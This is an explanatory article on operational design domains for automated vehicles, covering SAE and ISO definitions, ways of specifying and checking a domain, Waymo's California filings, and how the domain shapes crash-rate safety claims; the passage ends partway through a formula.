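# Operational Design Domains for Self-Driving Vehicles: Definition, Testing, Limits and Expansion

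## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to operate. It covers the type of road, speed, weather, lighting, location and often traffic. A robotaxi company, a truck developer and a carmaker may use similar sensors but have very different domains, and each company's safety claims apply only within its own domain.

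*Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has on file with California's regulators, lists all road types, all speed limits, all hours and all rain and fog. A driverless Waymo trip across San Francisco at two in the morning, in thick fog and heavy rain, is therefore inside the domain. The same trip, with the same car and software, would be outside the domain if ice covered the streets, because Waymo excludes driverless operation when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". A single icy patch would presumably not have this effect, but "widespread" leaves room for judgement, so a person or a piece of software has to decide when the ice has spread far enough.

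### The definition and its history

The usual definition comes from J3016, the field's standard vocabulary, which the engineering association SAE International first issued in January 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

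An ODD therefore belongs to a particular system or feature, not to a road or a make of car. One car can have a feature that drives in freeway jams and another that parks, each with its own ODD. Each feature has only one ODD, which can include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them meet their criteria at once. For example, a feature that requires lane lines is outside its ODD where one is missing, even on a dry road at noon.

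The words "specifically designed" mean that an ODD describes the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the vehicle to operate, not the full range it can handle. A car might get through a snowy street outside its ODD and still crash on a street within it. SAE International adds that a manufacturer may set the limits for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, so a narrow ODD does not by itself prove that the technology is weak.

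The standard illustrates the "presence or absence" of road characteristics with a highway driving feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using its map and the vehicle ahead. When they later fade for longer, it asks the person in the car to take over. The boundary of a domain is less sharp in traffic than in its written definition, because some conditions change quickly and the system itself determines when a change is serious enough to need a response.

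The first edition of SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms* (2014), used the term "driving mode" instead of "operational design domain" (ODD). The committee introduced ODD in the September 2016 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), and kept "driving mode" for a type of driving with its own demands, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling in a jam. That meaning doesn't cover rain, darkness or location, and by 2021 the committee was advising against the older term as imprecise. The current wording of the ODD definition dates from the June 2018 edition, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary.

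California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since put nearly the same sentence into law. The definition in its *Order to Adopt* leaves out the word "geographical", but the list of restrictions is open-ended, so this probably changes little. The term has also spread beyond vehicles, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses it for the target environment of any AI system.

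### The operational domain

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the SAE wording leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined and does not relate the ODD to the surroundings in which vehicles travel. Shakeri calls those surroundings (the terrain, built infrastructure, weather and traffic) the operational domain. The ODD is the subset of the operational domain in which engineers have designed a specific system to operate safely. The operational domain includes ice in San Francisco whether or not engineers planned for it.

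A small example makes the relation exact. Shakeri imagines a system that may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only at speeds up to 60 km/h. Three attributes describe its world: road type (motorway, regional or rural), presence of a pedestrian (true or false) and speed (a number). If D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the sets of values that these attributes can take, the operational domain is every combination of them:

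OD = D₁ × D₂ × D₃

The ODD is the part of this space in which all three statements about the system are true. Road type and pedestrians alone give six combinations, and the ODD includes only one of them, with the added condition of a speed limit. Each attribute's value depends on the time and place, so a statement that was true of a stretch of road can become false. If someone climbs over the barrier onto a motorway, that stretch is outside the ODD until the person has gone.

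Shakeri also distinguishes the ODD, a possibly infinite set of conditions, from the ODD specification, the finite list of statements engineers write to define that set. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but a system can have a well-chosen domain and a badly written specification of it.

### The driving task, fallback and the minimal risk condition

What a vehicle does at the edge of its domain depends on who is responsible for driving it, and J3016 defines terms for this. The driving task (formally, the "dynamic driving task") consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is not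 an ADS because it intervenes only for a moment. A system that steers and keeps its distance while a person watches the road is also not an ADS, because it performs only part of the task.

Fallback is what the person or the ADS does after a relevant failure or when the vehicle leaves the ODD. A person may continue driving manually. An ADS that performs fallback brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The 2016 edition required only "a condition"; the words "stable, stopped" were added later. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, or stop in its lane if circumstances allow nothing better.

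Waymo designs its ADS to be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition when a car meets conditions outside its operating parameters. The trip on the icy night in San Francisco should end this way. An ADS may drive outside its ODD for a short time while it reaches that condition, because the car may already be on ice.

A system can be able to drive but unable to perform the fallback. One of the standard's examples is a feature that drives the car in freeway traffic jams. When it reaches a crash scene that it cannot find a way around, it prompts the person in the car to take over, and that person steers past the wreck.

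An ADS may still need human help inside its ODD. In another of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD and cannot proceed. A person elsewhere gives it a new path, and the ADS then drives that path itself. This is remote assistance rather than remote driving, because the person does not steer or brake.

### Levels 3, 4 and 5

J3016 is best known for its six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At levels 0 to 2, a human driver performs at least part of the driving task, even if that part is only watching the road. At levels 3 to 5, an ADS performs the whole task while engaged, and these levels differ in who performs fallback and whether the ODD has limits.

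At level 3 the ODD is limited, and a person must be ready to take over on request. That person need not watch the road but may not sleep. At level 4 the ODD is still limited, but the ADS performs fallback and can reach a minimal risk condition without help, so anyone on board is a passenger and may sleep. At level 5 the ADS also performs fallback, and ISO's *Road Vehicles*, an international standard for specifying ODDs, calls the ODD "unlimited". In practice this means the car can drive anywhere in its region, and in all road conditions, that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. It could still pull over in a white-out or at a flooded road, as a sensible person would.

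An automation level conveys little about what a vehicle can do unless its ODD is also given. Driverless shuttles have run on enclosed courses at airports for decades, and SAE International counts them as level 4. Waymo's robotaxis also operate at level 4, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*. Neither vehicle needs a person for fallback inside its domain, but the shuttle follows a fixed course behind barriers, while the robotaxi drives among cyclists and delivery vans.

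A higher level does not necessarily mean a harder problem. A level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much more technically demanding than a level 4 shuttle on a closed course. The standard therefore treats the levels as names, not ranks, and requires both the level and the ODD to accurately describe any feature from level 1 to level 4.

The level is also weak evidence of how well a vehicle drives, because the manufacturer assigns it and no practical set of tests could establish it from outside. A feature that its maker designed for level 5 remains level 5 even if it encounters one road it cannot drive on. The level describes the intended division of roles under the conditions set out in the ODD. A company needs separate evidence of how well the vehicle drives.

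### The safety case

Companies set out that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated ODD. The California DMV's rules require the argument to show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The description of the case must cover, among other things, how the company tests its vehicles, maintains its fleet and responds to incidents. A company that wants to test or deploy vehicles without a driver must also include the ODD.

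Guidance from the University of York divides the task of showing that a vehicle is safe into three claims: the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and it then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by achieving a minimal risk condition. If a company cannot demonstrate enough safety within its chosen conditions, the guidance suggests that it may need to restrict them further. For example, engineers who cannot show that their car is safe on snow may remove snow from the domain, which makes the safety argument easier to make but limits it to fewer conditions.

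The second and third claims still apply when the domain shrinks, and if anything they matter more, because a vehicle with a small domain has more ways of leaving it.

### ODD, permitted ODD, scope of operation and service area

So far "ODD" has meant the conditions for which a manufacturer designed its system. News reports and official documents often use the same term for what a regulator has allowed, and they confuse both with where the cars are driving or where customers can get a ride. These are four different things, and different people decide them. The company in this table is invented.

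| Term | Who decides it | The invented company, one Tuesday at 3 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | The manufacturer, when it designs the system | All roads in a city and its county, freeways included, at any hour, in rain but not on snow |
| Permitted ODD | The regulator, on the company's application | The same, without freeways |
| Scope of operation | The company, sometimes hour by hour | The permitted ODD, without two low-lying districts that are under a flood warning until evening |
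| Service area | The company, as a commercial choice | The city only; empty cars use county roads to reach their depot |

That afternoon, reporters could correctly write that the company's cars can drive on freeways, that the state keeps them off freeways, that they are avoiding the low-lying districts, and that they serve only the city. These limits last for different lengths of time. The flood warning ends in the evening, while freeway trips have to wait for the regulator. The cars could not drive in snow even with a permit, because the manufacturer did not design the system for it. The service area is only a map of where people can book, while the other three kinds of limit can also cover weather, speed and hours.

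In California, the manufacturer identifies the ODD in its permit application, and the DMV decides whether to approve it. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may charge passengers for driverless rides. According to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and the commission approved the passenger service there on 14 August 2026. For almost nine months, Waymo had the DMV's permission to deploy driverless cars in the added territory but could not sell driverless rides there. The commission's letter describes the DMV's step as approval of an "expanded" ODD, which is common usage, but a permit enlarges the area where the cars may go without changing what the software can do.

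Regulatory approval does not mean that service begins immediately. When the California DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area, CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that Waymo had given no timetable for the new territory as a whole, although it planned to open in San Diego in mid-2026. After the commission's decision in August, eWeek cautioned that rides would not be available throughout the approved counties right away.

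The scope of operation can change much faster. Waymo tells regulators that it may alter the "operating parameters" of some or all of its cars at various times, for example by keeping them away from certain road features or restricting them in certain weather.

In November 2026, two of the four changed within days of each other. On 11 November, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). This reduced the permitted ODD, but only in California. Waymo then chose to take its cars off freeways in every market, which reduced its scope of operation outside California too. The company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses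 all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

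## How a domain is specified

An ODD has to be written down before a regulator can approve it or an engineer can test against it. Waymo's written ODD for California takes up about two pages and a map. ISO 34503, the international standard titled *Road Vehicles*, takes 29 pages to set out the attributes a company might include and how to describe them. The lengths differ partly because a permit application and a standard serve different purposes, but also because people disagree about how much a written domain should spell out.

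ISO published the standard in August 2023, and much of it comes from Britain. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), written for the standards body BSI and known as PAS 1883, had already arranged the attributes in a hierarchy. BSI has since replaced PAS 1883 with *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to the ISO standard that adds examples and drops the superseded material.

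The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE International, produced its own lexicon in 2020. ASAM, an association that standardises file formats and tools for automotive testing, says the lexicon is meant to give companies commonly defined terms and a framework for applying them. If two developers both exclude "heavy rain", a regulator needs to know whether they define it the same way.

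### Fixed surroundings

ISO 34503 sorts operating conditions into scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is anything that has a fixed location, including things that can change state, such as drawbridges and traffic lights.

A company describes geography through zones. A zone can be a state, a port, a school zone or a geofenced area, whose boundary is drawn on a digital map. It can also be temporary, such as a mobile work zone, or difficult for sensors and positioning, such as a street between tall buildings. When a company includes a zone, it includes everything inside unless it expressly excludes something. A geofence around a city therefore includes the city's tunnels, level crossings and roadworks by default.

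Road types include motorways, primary, radial, distributor and minor roads, slip roads, parking spaces, and spaces that vehicles share with pedestrians. The specification should state the speed limits for each. Because countries name their roads differently, a company has to define any local term it uses so that others can match it to the standard's categories.

The level below road type covers lanes, slopes, curves, signs, edges and surfaces, and is the first to include numerical limits. One of Khastgir's sample domains allows motorways, A-roads and B-roads but no minor roads. It requires at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide, on asphalt or concrete. Lane markings can be clear, blurred, temporary or absent, and the difference would matter a great deal to a feature that steers by them.

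The surface can also become icy, snow-covered, wet, flooded or dirty with leaves or mud. Khastgir separates standing water, which collects in a dip, from a flooded road, where water arrives faster than it can drain. Snow on the road is classed as scenery and falling snow as weather. The two often occur together, but a street can be icy under a clear sky, so a domain that excludes only snowfall would still include that street.

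### Weather and light

Khastgir supplies units for the weather and suggests bands that companies may use or replace.

| Condition | Measure | Suggested bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light: below 2.5; moderate: 2.5 to 7.6; heavy: 7.6 to 50; violent: 50 to 100; cloudburst: above 100 |
| Falling snow | How far a person can see | Light: more than 1 km; moderate: 0.5 to 1 km; heavy: less than 0.5 km |
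| Fog | Meteorological optical range, in metres | None |
| Light | Lux | Day: above 2,000; low ambient light: 1 to 2,000; night: below 1 |
| Wind | Metres per second, as an average and as a gust | Thirteen steps, from calm (up to 0.2) to hurricane force (32.7 and above) |

ISO 34503 has the same 2.5 mm/h limit for light rain. It also gives air temperature its own heading, whereas Khastgir had mentioned it only as something a company might add. Both documents count connectivity as an environmental condition, since some vehicles cannot drive without a mobile or satellite signal.

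Fog is measured by visibility, the distance over which air dims a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Khastgir warns that this measure applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Fog that blocks a camera's view may affect a sensor at another wavelength differently, and the effect depends on the size of the droplets as well as their number.

Rain is harder to specify than the table suggests because its intensity can change within seconds and over tens of metres. A company must therefore state the period and area over which it has averaged the figure. Rainfall might average 6 mm/h over an hour that included a five-minute downpour, but a car in the downpour would have met much heavier rain.

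A driverless pod trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, which Khastgir reproduces as a case study, shows why a company may still prefer numbers to bands. The pods could run in up to 10 mm/h of rain, which is just inside the "heavy" band. Specifying "moderate rain" would have excluded some rain the pods could run in, while "heavy rain" would have allowed up to five times their actual limit.

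Khastgir also advises developers to consider combinations of conditions, such as intense rain with strong wind. A vehicle that can handle each condition alone may not handle both together, and a table with one row per condition doesn't show this.

### Traffic and the vehicle's own speed

Dynamic elements are the things that move. Khastgir lists the attributes of traffic as density, volume, flow rate, the types of road user and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. Parked cars count as traffic, and animals count as road users. The revised scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

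The vehicle's own speed also belongs here, separate from the speed limit, which is a property of the road. A shuttle that never exceeds 25 km/h might legally use a street with a 50 km/h limit, but whether it can do so safely depends on the surrounding traffic.

Khastgir gives numerical bands for rain but not for traffic density. A company can describe density as "low", "medium" or "high", but unless it adds its own figures, readers cannot tell where medium ends. This omission matters because crowded streets are among the harder conditions for an ADS to handle.

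A domain mostly leaves out how other road users behave. It may include cyclists, but a cyclist swerving around a parked van at a particular moment is part of a scenario, the unit engineers use to test the system.

### Traffic law

Traffic law is hard to place in this scheme. The University of York's safety guidance *Defining the operating environment* reports a proposal that an ODD should describe the traffic laws and even the social norms of a place. Irvine (2023) instead treats the ODD as the conditions around the vehicle and develops a separate language for the rules of the road.

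It makes sense to specify traffic laws separately from physical conditions such as rain, because laws are requirements on the car's behaviour and can differ between cities even when the road, weather and traffic are the same. In Los Angeles, for example, drivers may usually turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City they usually may not.

When a company names a state or city in its ODD, its vehicles must follow that place's traffic rules, drive on its side of the road and interpret its signs, including the language on them. California requires companies to certify that their vehicles comply with state and local traffic rules within the ODD, and to update the vehicles when those rules change. A new local rule can therefore require engineering work even if the ODD's attributes stay the same.

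### Lists and silence

The simplest way to write a domain is a checklist with "yes" or "no" beside each attribute. Another is a set of short sentences that begin "we allow" or "we do not allow", followed by values. Khastgir shows both for the same imaginary system, but they differ on motorways. The checklist has "yes" beside them, while the sentences allow them except in rain. Anyone using only the checklist would send the vehicle onto motorways in rain, which is outside its domain.

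Describing a domain in sentences can also lose information. The checklist for the Olympic Park pods marks lying snow and standing water "small depths only", but the written version allows both without mentioning depth.

Neither form specifies whether an unmentioned attribute is inside the ODD. ASAM therefore distinguishes two modes. A restrictive definition excludes anything unmentioned, and a permissive definition includes it. An empty definition would allow a vehicle to drive nowhere in restrictive mode and everywhere the vocabulary covers in permissive mode. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machines, notes that the modes can apply to a whole definition or to a single attribute, so a company could be permissive about light and restrictive about road surfaces.

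ASAM recommends the restrictive mode for whole definitions, although it accepts that the permissive mode suits very wide domains. The argument for restriction is that no vocabulary is complete. If a taxonomy lists potholes and ruts but not sinkholes, a restrictive definition places a sinkhole in the road outside the domain, while a permissive one leaves its status unclear. The restrictive mode also fits SAE International's wording better, because engineers can hardly have "specifically designed" a system for something they did not foresee.

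Even a permissive definition should include some numerical limits. ASAM gives the example of a domain that allows every lane width in its vocabulary, which could require a normal car to operate in a lane 1.5 metres wide.

ISO 34503 arranges attributes in a hierarchy. A company that includes a broad attribute in its domain also includes all the predefined subattributes, even those it has not named. For example, "rain" covers every intensity of rain, so if the system can handle only light rain, the company has to write "light rain" instead.

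### Conditional rules

Some limits apply only in certain circumstances. ISO 34503 gives the example of a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. (Khastgir's earlier version had the same numbers in miles per hour, so they are clearly illustrations and not engineering advice.) In logical notation, the rule for rain is an implication:

rain > 0 ⇒ speed ≤ 40 km/h

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. On a dry road the first part is false, so the rule is satisfied at any speed, but the general limit of 70 km/h still applies.

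A condition can also include a time limit. ISO 34503 allows a boundary such as "up to two minutes of heavy rain", so a vehicle would not leave its domain every time it drove through the edge of a shower. However, the vehicle must then track how long the rain has lasted as well as how hard it is falling.

### Definitions that software can check

A person can't check a thousand such rules by eye, so large definitions need a format that software can read. ASAM published the concept for one, OpenODD, in February 2022 (ASAM, 2022) and released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can write an OpenODD definition in a spreadsheet, in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data) or in the language that ASAM already uses for test scenarios, and convert it between these forms.

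In its concept paper, ASAM requires every statement in a definition to be either true or false for a given situation. A situation with "rather poor" visibility, for example, must either meet the visibility condition or fail it. The definition then works like a database query that selects, from all the situations the vocabulary can describe, those that meet every condition.

Once two domains are in this form, software can compare them. In an example from ASAM, a city can have dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, while a vehicle can handle medium traffic, sun and rain but not cyclists. The comparison lists these gaps, and the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself in that city. It also shows that the city's traffic moves at up to 60 km/h, while the vehicle's top speed is 50 km/h. That mismatch is harmless if the vehicle can cope with faster traffic around it, so someone still has to interpret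 the output.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents a template for ISO 34503 written in Pkl, a language Apple developed to configure its products. The template defines which attributes exist, what type of value each takes and, for many, a default. It requires lane width to be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. Direction of travel has no default, so an engineer must choose left or right to produce a finished ODD. When the researchers entered a lane speed limit of 31, above the template's maximum of 30, the software rejected the definition and identified the line containing the error.

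This check catches errors in how a domain is written, but it does not determine whether a car on a particular street is inside that domain. Skoglund and colleagues leave checks during driving and comparisons between ODDs to future work. They also acknowledge that the translation from the ISO vocabulary into Pkl is delicate. A mistake in the translation would produce a definition that passes every test but has the wrong meaning.

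*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates an ODD definition written in YAML into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true together. The solver can check whether the definition contradicts itself and whether it is compatible with a description of the current situation.

The researchers' example is a parking assistant. It needs a space more than 12 metres long on a curve, and it must not operate where the surface has a puddle or snow and the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The solver correctly rejected a 13-metre space that was on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. In a speed test, the researchers checked up to 5,000 situations against domains with 6 and 1,000 variables, and the checking time rose roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

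The example also shows the limits of such a check. Because the exclusion requires both a bad surface and a bad location, a snow-covered space in any other location is inside the domain. The engineers may have intended this, or they may have written "and" where they meant "or". The solver would accept either version because both are logically consistent. If the description leaves out the surface, the solver can also assume a dry one and will find the situation compatible. A vehicle that used this check on the road would need a separate rule for missing readings.

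### A short domain and two situations

The following ODD is invented, but its parts come from the rules above. It describes a small robotaxi service in one town.

```
mode: restrictive
place: inside the town's ring road
road type: distributor roads, minor roads
road surface: dry, wet
rain: 0 to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute
visibility: at least 200 m
light: day, low ambient light, night
road users: motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians
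own speed: 0 to 70 km/h
condition: if rain > 0, own speed at most 40 km/h
```

Early one evening, a car is driving at 55 km/h on a dry distributor road inside the ring road. Visibility is 2 km, the light is fading, and the only other road users are two cars and a cyclist. The car is inside its ODD because the situation meets every condition in the ODD specification, including the one about rain, which is met because there is no rain.

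Ten minutes later a shower begins. Rain is falling at 3 mm/h, the road is wet, visibility has dropped to 900 metres and the car is still travelling at 55 km/h. The speed limit in rain is 40 km/h, so the car is outside its domain until it slows down. A checklist that tested each attribute separately would miss this, because each value is acceptable by itself. The rainfall is below 7.6 mm/h, wet roads are on the list and the speed is below 70 km/h.

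If the shower continues and water fills a dip in the road, the dip is outside the domain at any speed in restrictive mode, because the list of surfaces does not include standing water. If the engineers had chosen permissive mode and listed only exclusions, such as ice and snow, the dip would be inside the domain, with no change to the car or its software.

### Waymo's statement for California

Waymo's statement, which the California Public Utilities Commission published in August 2026, has six headings that match California's definition of an ODD more closely than they match ISO 34503. California's definition mentions geographic area, roadway type, speed range and environmental conditions, including weather and time of day. Waymo has a heading for each, plus one for what it calls dynamic operating parameters.

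Under roadway type, Waymo includes every kind of road and area that ride-hailing and goods delivery can reach, such as freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways. It lists no exclusions and does not specify lane widths, gradients or surfaces.

Waymo includes "all speed limits" under speed range, which describes the roads. It gives no maximum speed for the car itself, which would be a separate attribute under ISO 34503.

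The weather entry covers rain, fog and "other conditions". Its one exception, for widespread snow or ice, applies only to driverless operation, so a snowy street appears to be inside the domain when a trained driver is on board, even though the software is the same. Waymo adds that the ADS tends to drive more slowly as fog thickens or rain increases. This resembles a conditional rule, but nobody outside the company could check it without figures.

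The approved domain covers all hours of the day and night. A map defines its geographic area, which is the only part of the domain that has changed since March 2025.

The remaining heading contains Waymo's right, described earlier, to change its cars' operating parameters. The written ODD therefore sets an outer limit and doesn't show which roads the cars are avoiding on a given night.

Waymo's description leaves out most of the ISO 34503 hierarchy. It does not mention work zones, which the standard lists under both zones and temporary structures. It also omits floods and standing water, wind, smoke, traffic density, emergency scenes and the loss of a mobile signal. The words "all" and "other conditions" suggest that unmentioned conditions are included, but Waymo never declares a mode to confirm this.

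The natural reading includes work zones, since a freeway with a work zone is still a freeway. Floods are less clear. "All rain" covers falling water, but the taxonomy classes a flooded street as a road surface condition, and the only surface conditions Waymo explicitly excludes are snow and ice. Read literally, the statement includes a flooded underpass in the domain, which Waymo's engineers probably did not intend.

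The omission matters in practice because Waymo's cars have had trouble with both work zones and floods. A car that drives into floodwater has failed at the driving task if flooded roads are inside its ODD, but if they are outside, it has failed to recognise the edge of its domain. Which failure it was would affect where engineers look for the fault and what a regulator asks.

### The objection to "ODD taxonomies"

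Shakeri argues that ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 are taxonomies of the operational domain, which they mislabel as the ODD. An ODD changes whenever engineers alter a system's sensors or design, whereas a list of road types and rain intensities isn't specific to any system.

In the notation of the earlier example, the taxonomy supplies D₁, D₂ and so on, but not the statements that define an ODD. Two companies can therefore use every entry in ISO 34503 correctly and still describe domains that have nothing in common.

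The ISO committee partly accepts this. It defines an operational domain separately and presents its taxonomy as a way of specifying "operating conditions which enable the definition" of an ODD. Yet the relevant chapter is titled "ODD taxonomy", and the standard is confusing about a related term, the target operational domain, which means the conditions in the place where a vehicle will be deployed. The committee writes in one passage that the target domain is often a superset of the ODD, and a few lines later that the ODD of any vehicle operating there should be a superset of the target domain. It then allows that either can be the superset. Shakeri, in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, lists seven overlapping terms from this one standard, including "ODD properties", "ODD boundary" and "ODD exit".

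Much of this dispute is about names, and an engineer can use the ISO lists without taking a side. But the wrong name encourages engineers to believe that they know the domain once they have filled in the lists. The lists supply vocabulary for describing a domain, but the evidence that a vehicle can handle 7 mm/h of rain has to come from its sensors, brakes and test results.

Waymo's statement describes the ODD of two vehicle platforms, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai, in the same words. If an ODD changes with the hardware, as Shakeri's definition suggests, either the two vehicles were designed for exactly the same conditions or the statement is not detailed enough to show where their ODDs differ.

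### Broad and detailed statements

Some researchers find ISO 34503 too detailed for ordinary use. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) proposes an intermediate level of detail that scientists, companies, regulators and journalists could use to compare systems. It assumes that a vehicle able to use a road type can handle the markings, signs and surfaces usually found there. It leaves out wind and temperature and reduces weather to a few codes, such as D for a system that needs dry conditions and R for one that can also handle rain and wet roads but not frost.

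Such a scheme would show that one robotaxi runs in the rain and another does not. But it would hide differences that determine whether a trip is safe, because R would cover both drizzle and cloudbursts.

There are better reasons than convenience to define a domain broadly. If a car crashes in a storm, a company that specified "up to 7.6 mm/h" of rain can argue that the rain was heavier, but a company that specified "all rain" has no such excuse. Long lists of permitted conditions also go out of date and still miss some. If a system can drive in nearly all conditions, a short statement with a few exclusions describes it more accurately.

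A definition needs enough detail for somebody to check the boundary. ISO 34503 leaves the level of detail to whoever writes the definition, but it requires objective boundaries and a list of the attributes that will inform testing. Waymo presumably has a threshold for "widespread" ice in its software, but California's published statement does not include it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a car that kept driving on an icy night broke the rule.

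Detail is therefore most useful for the conditions a company excludes. "All times of day" needs no figures in lux, because the car has no boundary to detect. Excluding snow and ice, however, requires a measurable threshold. Waymo could add one, and a sentence on floods and work zones, without making its statement much longer.

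## How the domain limits a safety claim

The same car and software will crash more often in some conditions than in others, so a safety case has to state its ODD. Much of the public evidence about safety consists of crash rates, which depend heavily on where and when a fleet drives.

### Crash rates and the mix of miles

A fleet's overall crash rate is an average in which each condition counts in proportion to the miles the fleet drives in it:

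overall crash rate = sum over conditions of (share of miles in the condition × crash rate in the condition)

The conditions can be road types, cities, hours of the day or combinations of these, as long as every mile belongs to exactly one condition, so that the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a robotaxi company drives 95% of its miles on city streets, where its cars crash once per million miles, and 5% on freeways, where they crash four times per million miles. Its overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 crashes per million miles. The company then opens more freeway routes, and the freeway share of its miles rises to 30%. The overall rate becomes 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 4 = 1.9, an increase of 65%, even though the software and the crash rate on each type of road have not changed.

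A comparison with human drivers can hide the weakness on freeways. Suppose people in the same city crash twice per million miles on streets and three times on freeways.

| Freeway share of miles | Invented company | Human drivers, same mix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15 | 2.05 | 44% lower |
| 30% | 1.90 | 2.30 | 17% lower |
| 100% | 4.00 | 3.00 | 33% higher |

At first the company could truthfully advertise 44% fewer crashes than human drivers, even though on freeways its cars crashed a third more often than human drivers did.

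On real roads, however, freeways may have the lower crash rate. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), a summary of two studies of human crash records, reports that the fatal crash rate in the 50 most populous US urban areas is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. A company whose cars followed a similar pattern might have 1 crash per million miles on streets and 0.4 on freeways. Raising the freeway share of its miles from 5% to 30% would then lower its overall rate from 0.97 to 0.82, again with no change in how the cars drive.

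A condition outside the ODD should have a share of zero, so its crash rate adds nothing to the sum. If the ODD excludes ice, a crash-free record on dry streets is therefore compatible with any crash rate on ice.

Crash rates can also change with the software. In a study of how insurers could price coverage for driverless fleets, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) treats each software release as an abrupt change in risk. An insurer can assume that a city's human drivers will drive much the same next year, but can't assume this of a fleet after an update. A precise safety claim therefore has to specify the software version as well as the domain.

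### Using risk to set the boundary

A company can also use crash rates to choose its domain. It sets the highest rate it will accept, estimates the rate in each condition and excludes the conditions where the rate is above that limit. *Identifying the Operational Design Domain for an Automated Driving System through Assessed Risk* (Lee et al., 2020) applies this idea to geography. According to Skoglund and colleagues, the method uses statistics to map the regions where the risk is acceptable, and those regions form the ODD.

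Suppose the invented company accepts at most 1.5 crashes per million miles. If that limit applies to each road type, the company must exclude freeways, where the rate is 4 crashes per million miles. If it applies only to the overall rate, freeways can stay as long as they make up no more than a sixth of the miles, since the rate on other roads is 1 and 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 4 = 1.5. An overall limit is hard to defend to a passenger whose whole trip is on a freeway, because the rate there is still 4.

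A company that sets a limit for each condition must also decide how finely to divide the conditions. The freeway rate of 4 crashes per million miles might combine a rate of 1.25 by day, when 80% of the freeway miles are driven, with a rate of 15 at night. By treating day and night separately, the company could exclude the more dangerous night driving and keep most of its freeway miles. Dividing further by weather and traffic might let it keep more, but each division leaves fewer miles from which to estimate a rate.

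*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar et al., 2020) starts from the safety case, which has to show that the vehicle will not leave its ODD while driving itself. This requirement favours boundaries that a company can enforce. The company can exclude night driving with a clock, but to exclude low sun in the cameras it would have to predict the glare on every street along the route.

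### Deriving the boundary from data

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives the ODD's boundary from recorded situations instead of an expert's list. Each situation becomes a point whose coordinates are measurements. For a car, these might be rainfall, speed and visibility. Some points belong to the ODD and others are known to lie outside it.

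The method places a bell-shaped function on each inside point, with a value of 1 at the point itself and values closer to 0 further away. For a new situation x, it combines the values from all N points:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

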